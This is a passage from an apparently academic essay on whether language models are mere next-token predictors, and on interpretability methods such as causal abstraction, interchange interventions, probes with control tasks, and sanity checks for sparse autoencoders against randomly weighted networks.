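According to Grzankowski and colleagues, the prediction that a model will fail when someone changes the details of the story comes from a specific hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. A critic might credit the training explanation with this prediction, but training on text is compatible with both that hypothesis and a general ability to represent beliefs.

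A model's training can help explain its behaviour, even though the slogan "it merely predicts tokens" explains nothing alone. McCoy and colleagues added facts about which sentences are likely and which tasks are common, and made predictions that no description of GPT-4's mental abilities would have suggested. Saying that GPT-4 "understands ciphers" gives us no reason to expect it to succeed with shifts of 1 and 3 but fail with 2, so training explains these errors better.

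Even so, this explanation is compatible with some claims that a model reasons. People also find likely sentences easier to process, and at least sometimes they do better on a task they have practised than on a similar new one. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people are less sensitive than models to likelihood and practice, but they didn't test people. The cipher results are evidence against a narrower claim, that GPT-4 applied the same general rule to every shift.

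Exclusion arguments work differently, as an example of Putnam's shows. An ant crawling across sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and didn't mean to draw anyone, so the line in itself doesn't depict him. Similarly, Bender and colleagues argue that a language model's text can't express communicative intent, partly because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

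Grzankowski and colleagues object that a model might learn to represent what people think and want because this helps it predict their writing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also encourages this, since the scores come from a network that estimates human preferences. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that pretraining doesn't directly reward a network for representing the world, but that the network might still learn to do so because it helps predict text. Exclusion arguments also need a premise about what a mind requires, such as a body, and cognitive scientists disagree about most of these premises.

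The comparison with the ant has a further weakness. The ant would have traced the same line even if Churchill had looked different, but a model that learned from people's writing about Churchill would probably produce different sentences about him if they had written different things. This dependence on what people wrote may not be enough to give the model's sentences meaning.

### Reports of conscious experience

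Grzankowski and colleagues concede one case to the critics, which is when models describe having feelings or experiences. People have written many descriptions of their experiences, so a model that learned from this writing could produce similar text whether or not it had any experiences. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this is plausibly a complete explanation of how models can generate these reports, and that it competes with the explanation that the models are conscious.

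Accepting one of the two explanations may not require rejecting the other. Children learn the word "pain" from other people, and they are still in pain when they use it. A conscious model could also have learned from text how to describe what it felt. Even so, if a model would be about equally likely to produce the report with or without experiences, the report is very weak evidence that it has them. The critic can therefore dismiss the report as evidence without showing that the model is not conscious.

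Knowing how people write about grief may be enough for a model to describe it convincingly, but a model that had learned only how people write about sums would usually get a new sum wrong. The argument that a model's descriptions of experience don't show it is conscious would be much weaker if the model's training text had never mentioned experiences.

### Play-Doh and WD-40

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, an earlier paper by Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, argues that further training gives a model a new function. It starts from the view that a thing's function is what its makers designed it to do, and adds that functions can change. Play-Doh, for example, was originally a wallpaper cleaner. It became a toy after children began to play with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds and sold it as one.

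WD-40 is a spray for driving water out of machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant or to remove rust, but there is little sign that the company has changed the basic product to make it better at either. According to the paper, its function is still only to displace water. A new use changes a product's function only if the makers also adapt the product to that use.

The paper compares language models to Play-Doh, which was sold as wallpaper cleaner before it was adapted into a toy, because post-training similarly adapts models to answering questions or giving advice. It adds that anyone who denies that this adaptation gives a model a new function will have trouble explaining why they call the model a token predictor. The model also just multiplies numbers, and we call it a predictor only because developers adjusted the multiplication to predict tokens.

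In their second argument, they compare the slogan to gene-centred biology, which treats genes as the only things that natural selection acts on. Critics of that view point to selfish genetic elements, stretches of DNA that spread by making extra copies of themselves and can disrupt the genome they belong to. To understand this conflict, biologists have to consider selection on the whole genome as well as on its parts. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, which get copied, from interactors, such as organisms, whose interactions with their environment determine which replicators spread.

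On this analogy, a model assembles a paragraph by predicting tokens, but to explain why the paragraph answers the question, we also need to know how it is organised. The evidence offered is that a network learns complex relations among many tokens, not just which token follows which. This is a good reason to describe a model at a higher level. But a base model has learned such relations before post-training, so the analogy with genes doesn't support the claim that post-training changes a model's function, which rests only on the Play-Doh argument.

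### What reward training does to the probabilities

There is an obvious reply to the Play-Doh argument, which is that a chatbot still produces a probability for every possible next token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) agrees that it does, and describes reward training as deforming the model's original probabilities. In a common version of this training, the ideal result is

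$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) \times e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here x is the prompt, y is a whole reply, r is its reward, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old probabilities. Suppose a base model has a 90% chance of continuing a question with more questions and a 10% chance of answering it. If more questions earn a reward of 0, an answer earns 3, and β is 1, the formula multiplies the answer's probability by e³, or about 20, and then rescales both probabilities so they sum to 1. The answer's probability rises from 10% to 69%. The chain rule then turns the new probabilities of whole replies into next-token probabilities.

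The reply is therefore correct about the output, but that doesn't refute the Play-Doh argument. Play-Doh might still clean wallpaper, but it would be a toy even so. On this account, a thing's function depends on what its makers adapted it to do, which the form of a model's output doesn't determine.

A function also sets a standard for doing well, and there is some evidence from calibration that reward training changes a model's function. A good predictor of text is calibrated, so that tokens it gives a 70% probability come next about 70% of the time. Pretraining rewards calibration. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* explains that reward training makes calibration worse, because it concentrates probability on preferred replies without a matching gain in accuracy. It makes more sense to say that developers are adapting a chatbot to give better replies, and accepting some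 loss of calibration, than to say that they are damaging something whose only function is still to predict text.

The argument is weaker for the first stage of post-training, which usually keeps the next-token loss but can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) studied how models interpret "some", which people often take to mean "some but not all", although logically it allows "all". The base version of the open model OLMo-3 favoured the everyday reading in 75.6% of cases. The figure fell to 39.7% after supervised training on written-out reasoning, but was 78.2% after reinforcement learning on mathematics from the same base model.

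In this comparison, training that kept the next-token loss changed the model's reading of "some", while training that replaced that loss had little effect on it. The pattern was different in Tülu-3, another open model, where the everyday reading fell from 46.2% to 14.1% when developers trained the model on people's preferences between replies. To predict what a stage of training will do, we need to know what text or rewards it used, because the name of the objective is a poor guide.

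The effects of earlier training also persist when a model's function changes. McCoy and colleagues compare language models to the human back, which inherited its basic plan from animals that walked on four legs. Walking upright strains it, and biologists attribute some back pain to this history. Similarly, a chatbot's function may now be to answer questions, but its trouble with an unlikely message in a cipher still comes from the text it first learned to predict.

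## Whether a network runs a particular algorithm

Knowing what text a network learned from helps us predict its errors, but it doesn't settle which procedure the network follows when it gets a sum or a cipher right. To find that out, researchers have to examine the network's internal computations. They can do this more thoroughly than anyone can with a brain, because they can record every number in a running network and change any of them.

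Many researchers use causal abstraction to draw conclusions about algorithms from such experiments. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing part of the network's state has the same effect as changing the matching variable in the algorithm. Chalmers's automata with several parts rest on a similar idea. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard propose causal abstraction as an account of what it takes for any system to implement a computation.

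### Swapping part of a network's state

The main example is a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. Two circles and two smiling faces are alike. A circle with a square and a smile with a frown are also alike. Two circles and a smile with a frown are not. Humans and chimpanzees can do this task, but pigeons and other primates have not shown that they can.

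One obvious algorithm uses two intermediate variables. L records whether the left pair matches, R records whether the right pair matches, and the answer is "alike" if L and R are equal.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a network for this task that is small enough to check by hand. Each picture is a 0 or a 1, with x₁ and x₂ on the left and x₃ and x₄ on the right. The first layer has four units:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2) \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$$
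$$h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4) \qquad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3)$$

Both of a pair's units are 0 if the pair matches; otherwise, one of them is 1. The later layers answer "alike" when both pairs match or neither does. We can therefore propose that h₁ and h₂ together hold L, and h₃ and h₄ together hold R.

An interchange intervention tests whether a network runs a particular algorithm by replacing part of the network's internal state with the corresponding state from another input. Here we run the network on one input, the base, but replace h₃ and h₄ with their values from a second input, the source.

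| Run | Left pair | Right pair | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | 0 0 | 0 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | not alike |
| Source input | 0 1 | 1 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | not alike |
| Base input with h₃ and h₄ from the source | 0 0 | 0 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | alike |

The algorithm predicts this result. It takes L from the base input, where the left pair matches, and R from the source input, where the right pair matches, so it answers "alike". The network answered "alike" on neither of the original inputs, so the swap can't have just carried over the source's answer.

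A network that had memorised the answers to all sixteen possible inputs, with one unit for each, would be right just as often. But it would have no group of units that held R, so swaps like this one would fail. Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

### Alignment maps

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own unit. Suppose two units have activations u and v, and later layers use u + v as L and u − v as R. Neither unit holds L or R alone, so swapping either unit's activation changes both. But if we plot u against v and turn the axes by 45 degrees, L lies along one axis and R along the other. We can swap L or R alone on the turned axes, then turn the axes back.

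An alignment map is the function that translates a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. It has to be reversible so that researchers can return to the network's own activations after a swap. If φ is the map and h is the state of a layer, the state after swapping R is

$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{base}}) \text{ with the coordinates for } R \text{ taken from } \phi(h_{\text{source}})\big)$$

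Geiger and other colleagues developed a method called distributed alignment search to find such maps. A researcher chooses a layer and decides how many coordinates each variable gets. A training program then adjusts the map, but not the network, until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. When Geiger and these colleagues applied the method to a network trained on the pairs task, they could not match L and R to sets of units directly, but they could match them using a rotation.

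Rotations are linear maps, meaning that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, partly because these have worked for many tasks, including arithmetic, sentiment and board games. Another reason is that a layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can directly use a variable that lies along a direction. Neuroscientists similarly assume that other brain areas could easily use information that a linear map can extract from brain activity.

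The definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity, and some networks encode variables non-linearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to repeat strings of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the string as a size, so several symbols could overlap. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly. Others cite the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, as a counterexample, but Geiger, Harding and Icard count that as a linear feature with more than one dimension.

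### Any algorithm that gives the right answers

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that, under five assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network N and any algorithm A:

$$\exists \phi \;\; \forall x \;\; \forall I : \quad N_{\phi}(x, I) = A(x, I)$$

Here x is an input and I is any set of interchange interventions. N_φ(x, I) is the network's answer when someone carries out those swaps through the map φ, and A(x, I) is the algorithm's answer after the matching swaps. The assumptions are:

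1. The possible inputs are countable, so someone could in principle list them one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same state.
3. From every layer, each possible answer is within reach, because some state of that layer makes the network prefer it outright.
4. The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
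5. The network solves the task, giving the correct answer to every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly meets the second assumption, if we ignore that real computers round numbers. The third assumption can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

The fifth assumption requires the algorithm to solve the same task as the network, so the two agree on every ordinary input. Nobody can therefore use the theorem to show that a network that adds is really multiplying. But the theorem does cover different algorithms that give the same answers, and people who disagree about how a chatbot adds two numbers are arguing about algorithms of this kind.

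### How the proof works

Since no two inputs produce the same state in a layer, we can give every state its own serial number. The map φ can write this number into all of the layer's coordinates. Suppose the base input in the pairs task has serial number 5 and the source input has 12. If the layer has three coordinates, one for L, one for R and one left over, φ maps the base state to (5, 5, 5) and the source state to (12, 12, 12). To find the value of R from its coordinate, we look up which input has that number and check whether its right pair matches. We could find the value of any other variable, in any other algorithm, in the same way.

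Now we swap R and get (5, 12, 5). No ordinary input produces a mixture of serial numbers, so we can choose which network state it turns back into. We work out what the algorithm would answer with L from input 5 and R from input 12, then pick an unused state that makes the network give that answer.

The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. A small enough change to it leaves the answer the same, so there are uncountably many such states. There are only countably many possible mixtures, so we never run out of states. The full proof repeats this procedure layer by layer.

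In this construction, whoever builds the map runs the algorithm, and the network only has to turn the chosen state into an answer. Putnam similarly consulted the automaton's table before labelling the rock. The new result is harder to dismiss because these swaps change the network's answer, always as the algorithm requires, whereas Putnam's labels covered one run and changed nothing in the rock. The map therefore satisfies the counterfactual requirement, and each variable has its own coordinate. But the states that share a value of R may have nothing else in common, so the map would fail a requirement that states be natural.

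### Maps for untrained networks

A map may exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps and tested them on swaps they had not used in training. They used the pairs task with four random numbers in place of each picture, and a network with three layers of 16 units that solved it almost perfectly. They compared three algorithms that differ in what they store before reaching the answer. The task has only two possible answers, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

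| What the algorithm stores | Linear maps | Non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | Much less accurate in the third layer | Nearly perfect in every layer |
| Whether the left pair matches | Much less accurate in the third layer | Nearly perfect in every layer |
| The first picture itself | About 50% | About 50% |

A researcher using linear maps would have concluded that L and R are easier to find in the early layers than in the third, but this difference disappears with non-linear maps.

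They then tried untrained networks with random weights. The most complex maps still reached over 80% accuracy for the algorithm that stores whether each pair matches. These networks don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and they can hardly be running an algorithm that solves it. The map must have supplied most of the missing computation. As a network trained, simpler maps gradually became accurate too.

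With the full training set, the map for the algorithm that stores the first picture never got past 55%, even on the examples it was trained on, although the theorem implies that this algorithm should fit the trained network as well as the others do. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it fitted those over 99% of the time. They concluded that a perfect map was probably too complicated for the kind of function they were using. They also found no evidence that the network had lost the information about the first picture, since no two of the 1.28 million inputs they checked produced the same state.

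Distances between the network's states suggest why the map was so hard to learn. In the third layer, the closest states were about 0.0003 apart when the inputs agreed on both L and R, and about 0.015 apart when they didn't. The corresponding distances between the inputs were 0.085 and 0.16. The network gave inputs with the same relations nearly identical states, with only slight differences depending on which pictures they contained. This is a fact about how the network works, and researchers noticed it because their map was too weak to compensate for it.

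They also tested language models from the Pythia family on a more realistic task. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. If the order is ABAB, the algorithm answers with the second name. Otherwise, it answers with the first.

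Only the two larger of the four model sizes tested, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. In the 410-million-weight model, the most complex map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model only began to master the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

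Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, since building it requires complete knowledge of the network and its states. The maps they trained worked on new sentences, but those sentences contained names from the maps' training data. When they used different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the untrained model. They could still align the trained model perfectly using a non-linear map, and fairly well using a linear one. So the map for the untrained model had probably learned facts about particular names, not a general way to find the sentence pattern.

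### When we know which algorithm is right

One further experiment used networks whose algorithm was known in advance. The task was to evaluate a logical formula about three pairs, which we can call P, Q and S, each of which either matches or doesn't. There are two equivalent ways to write the formula:

$$(P \text{ and } Q) \text{ or } (Q \text{ and } S) \;=\; Q \text{ and } (P \text{ or } S)$$

The formula "(P and Q) or (Q and S)" is logically equivalent to "Q and (P or S)". An algorithm for the first formula stores "P and Q" and "Q and S", while one for the second stores Q and "P or S". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the first algorithm's variables in particular units of its second layer, and another network to do the same with the second algorithm's variables. They then tested both algorithms on each network.

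When they left the units unchanged or applied a linear map, the algorithm they had trained into the network scored perfectly in that layer. The other algorithm scored about 75% in the first network and about 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, these differences almost vanished, and both algorithms appeared to fit both networks.

This is good evidence that restricted maps can distinguish between algorithms and that unrestricted ones may fail to. It doesn't show that linear maps always find the right algorithm, because the training method put the variables in separate units, where a simple map was bound to find them. A network trained without that method might store the same variables along a curve, where a linear map could miss them.

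Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers may overlook an algorithm that the network uses if they allow only linear maps, but may find one that it doesn't use if they allow complex maps. Linear maps also sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the network got the task right, so even linear maps may learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction isn't enough by itself, and that the choice of map has to depend on what researchers have reason to believe about the network.

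### Accepting that every algorithm fits

Geiger, Harding and Icard read the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's triviality arguments, and are inclined to accept its conclusion. On their account, a system implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps, and they are willing to permit any map. They rely on an account of causation on which a good explanation helps someone control a system and work out what would happen if things were different. Even a very strange map does this, because someone who had it could change R without disturbing L and get the predicted answer.

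A small circuit shows how much they accept. It uses all four pictures to compute, in one step, whether the two pairs are alike, and copies the result to the output. It also computes L, but nothing else in the circuit uses L, and no part of it computes R. We can still define R as equal to L when the result is "alike" and the opposite of L when it isn't. With this change of variables, the circuit counts as computing L and R and comparing them, and every swap gives the right output.

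Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that many people would deny that this circuit really uses the two-variable algorithm. They attribute this intuition to our standards for good explanation, and say that a claim about implementation can be true without explaining much. If we wanted to understand only one fixed set of inputs and outputs, in one system at one time, they think causal abstraction would be nearly all we could ask for. But we usually want to know what a system will do with inputs that nobody has tried, or after it has learned something else.

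Their example is a child who succeeds with shapes and faces and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child has learned the two-variable algorithm, we should expect success when arrows replace the faces, because the child only has to work out R from the arrows and then compare it with L as before. If the child fails, we were wrong about what the child had learned. We have no such reason to expect success from the one-step circuit, because it has no separate part for R and might have to learn the right answer for every new combination of shapes and arrows.

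They also cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to predict how language models would handle variants of a task. In one task, the model had to say whether a price was between two numbers, and the price might be in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Finding the variables inside the model helped predict whether it would answer correctly, including in cases where other methods could fail.

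We may also prefer an algorithm that fits a network imperfectly because it helps us predict what the network will do. If a network wrongly treats one pair as matching, an algorithm that includes this mistake will fit the network better than the ordinary one. But the ordinary algorithm is simpler and may better predict the network's behavior on other inputs. It also lets us say that the network has misrepresented the pair, which makes no sense if we count the mistake as part of the algorithm.

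### Does this answer the problem or move it?

By this standard, some claims about algorithms are informative even though every algorithm fits under some map. A researcher can find a map using one set of inputs, keep it fixed and test it on others, where it might fail. The test with new names did this and separated a trained language model from an untrained one. On this point, Geiger, Harding and Icard are close to Curtis-Trudel, who accepted that everything runs every program but wanted to fix the labels before making predictions.

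They write that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding the strange maps, even with multi-layered non-linear functions. This is true only of the algorithm that stores the first picture. The same kind of function easily found maps for the other two, so their description may make the maps sound harder to find than they are.

Success on new inputs isn't always enough to choose between algorithms, either. In the experiment with the logical formula, non-linear maps made both algorithms fit even on new test examples. Those examples came from the same range of random numbers as the training examples, so perhaps more unusual ones would have separated the algorithms. But the result would then depend on which inputs we chose, and no finite set of inputs rules out every strange map. The perfect map in the theorem covers all possible inputs. Researchers can't construct it from a sample, which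 limits what they can learn about the network but doesn't make the map false.

The unmodified network's answers can't show which of two algorithms it runs if both give the same answer to every input, as the two ways of writing the formula do. Further training might help, if one algorithm would make some new task easier to learn than the other would. But to use this as a test, we would need to know how the network learns, and Geiger, Harding and Icard agree that causal abstraction doesn't include this.

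They suggest that an algorithm will predict well if its variables correspond to things that are "native to how the system works". This raises the old question about natural states again, now as a question about what counts as "native". If "native" just means "useful for predicting new behaviour", we would be explaining good predictions by saying that the variables are good for prediction. The suggestion needs evidence about the network's own variables that doesn't come from testing the algorithm in question.

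### Reasons to prefer some maps

The network's design provides some of this evidence. If later layers take weighted sums, they could directly use the quantities that a linear map picks out. A map with eight non-linear layers can do a lot of computation before and after each swap, and the network may not do that computation anywhere. This is a reason to distrust very complex maps, but it doesn't rule out curved representations, which a network could process over several layers. In Anthropic's study of line breaks, for example, researchers could describe the helical curves simply and connect them to what the model does next.

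The strictest option is to treat the network's own units as the variables, without any translation. Researchers had largely given up on this for language models because a single neuron (a hidden unit in one part of each layer) often responds to several unrelated things. In 2026, researchers reconsidered whether this approach could work in several studies.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the classic evidence. Much of it came from the image model InceptionV1, which had a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the model's design, made worse by weak tools, and reports that after ordinary design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer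 are easy to interpret.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports that neurons in language models are predictable, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that only a few matter at a time. The model tested activates only some of its sub-networks, called experts, for each token. Keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and setting the rest to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%.

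Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. In an open Llama model, one neuron is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Those inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds the token "John" for both. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

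If these findings hold up, researchers could fix part of a map in advance by describing what each neuron does before anyone proposes an algorithm. Nobody could then adjust the descriptions to make a favoured algorithm fit. Neuron descriptions may also remain useful after further learning, which is one thing Geiger, Harding and Icard want from an explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their original versions and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining.

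But the neuron results don't yet identify any algorithm. We can know that a neuron adds "John" without knowing how the model arrived at John as the right answer. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a single variable in an algorithm may correspond to a large group of them. Deciding which neurons belong in the group is then another free choice in the description. In the pairs task, Sutter and colleagues searched for the best groups of units and still generally got lower accuracy than with a rotation.

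The groups may also get bigger as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Goodfire's figures on how few neurons matter come from a single model. It repeats the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons.

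## Checks that an interpretability result is about the model

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. A scan measures so many places that some will seem to respond by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. If a method would find a satisfying explanation in any network, we learn nothing specific to this network when the method finds one here.

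The paper demonstrates this with BERT, a language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. When the random network was given 300 sentences from film reviews, parts of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than guessing. A standard correction should remove the correlations, as it would have for the salmon. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network still passes on traces of the words it receives, and words like "awful" are good evidence of whether a review is positive.

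A simple check is to repeat the whole analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism, as Sutter and colleagues did when they fitted maps to untrained networks. Researchers can randomise all of the weights or only some layers, or keep the network and shuffle the labels. Twenty random versions are enough for the usual 5% standard, because a result that beats all of them has a p-value of 1/21, or just under 0.05. Passing this check shows that the result depends on something the network learned, but not that the researchers have described it correctly.

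### Probes and random labels

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. By 2019, probes could identify a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model, about 97% of the time. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether ELMo had represented the parts of speech or the probes had learned them from their labelled training examples.

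Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. If "cat" got the tag for adverbs, it kept that tag in every sentence. ELMo couldn't have learned these labels, so a probe could predict them only by memorising which tag went with which word. They called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

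| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was the most accurate, but it did almost as well with meaningless labels. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was lower (26.0 versus 31.4). It may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because that layer made it easier to tell which word was which.

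*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on random labels and so looked less selective than its rivals, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether random labels guarantee that the network has no information about them. That objection seems fair, because each label depends only on the word, and the activations carry information about the word.

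Researchers can also design a control to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control's AUC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

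A good control shows that the probe would not have "found" just any property we gave it labels for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, goes further and takes high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property. Even if it does, the network may never use what it encodes. To show that ELMo uses parts of speech to predict words, we would need an experiment that changes the parts of speech encoded in the network.

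### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers using a probe choose the property in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate properties. The autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild the language model's activations by adding together a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers hope that it corresponds to one concept.

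A dictionary may have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually get a language model to describe them. The model is given texts that activate a feature and writes a description, such as "words for measurements". A model then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the feature. Good predictions don't necessarily mean that the autoencoder has found the network's own concepts.

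In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random versions as for the originals. When they kept the trained model but replaced every incoming word with fresh random noise, the scores fell to near chance. Good scores apparently depended much more on consistent words in the input than on whether the network had learned anything.

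Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues suggest that language already has the kind of structure that autoencoders detect, because any given concept comes up rarely, and that random networks preserve or even sharpen it. If so, a feature for "Tuesday" in a random network is real and its description is correct, but it reflects the text. Heap and colleagues claim only that these scores can't show whether autoencoders find anything more in trained models.

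*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained model and made parts of the autoencoder random. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for their descriptions, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. They also did as well on a test of causal editing, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. A successful edit might change the country the model gives for Paris to Japan without changing the language it gives, French.

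This comparison is less damaging than it sounds. The autoencoders that came closest to the ordinary ones could adjust each direction as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees. A direction could then be 0.8 parts random and 0.6 parts learned (the squares add up to 1), which leaves a lot of room for learning. When the directions were completely fixed, causal editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and in one design the autoencoder captured 58% of the variation in the activations instead of 85%.

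Their other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. They trained four autoencoder designs on these activations. All four captured about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations quite well from the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

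At least one measure, whether the same features reappear when an autoencoder is retrained, does separate trained networks from random ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting point. They called a feature stable if a close match appeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders. About 52% of features were stable, and about 10% appeared in almost none of the others. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share collapsed, although descriptions of its features could still score well. In the trained GPT-2, removing stable features damaged predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

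Stability across training runs shows that a feature is not an accident of one run. But stability depends partly on the autoencoder's design. An older design had 81% stable features but rebuilt the activations less accurately. Unstable features are also not always noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that together they covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so different runs may have divided the same real structure differently. A stable feature could still have the wrong name, and several ways of dividing the activations might be equally good.

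### How many explanations fit one small network

Even if a claim passes all of these checks, and the network does contain parts that behave as some algorithm requires, another algorithm might pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively.

Their main example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations, including these two:

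$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B)$$
$$(A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A)$$

Méloux and colleagues studied a small network that computes XOR, with two hidden layers of three units each. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is deleted. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logical operation, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 altogether.

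They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places where interchange interventions would match them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways, not counting mappings that were contained in larger ones. These rival explanations used ordinary groups of units and ranges of activation, unlike the bizarre maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem.

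If two algorithms both get a perfect intervention score, then by the test for emptiness the score favours neither. Searching for rival algorithms therefore keeps us from saying "the network uses this algorithm" when the evidence shows only that it is one of several that fit. The search doesn't tell us which to choose, and preferring the simplest explanation wasn't enough to pick one out either.

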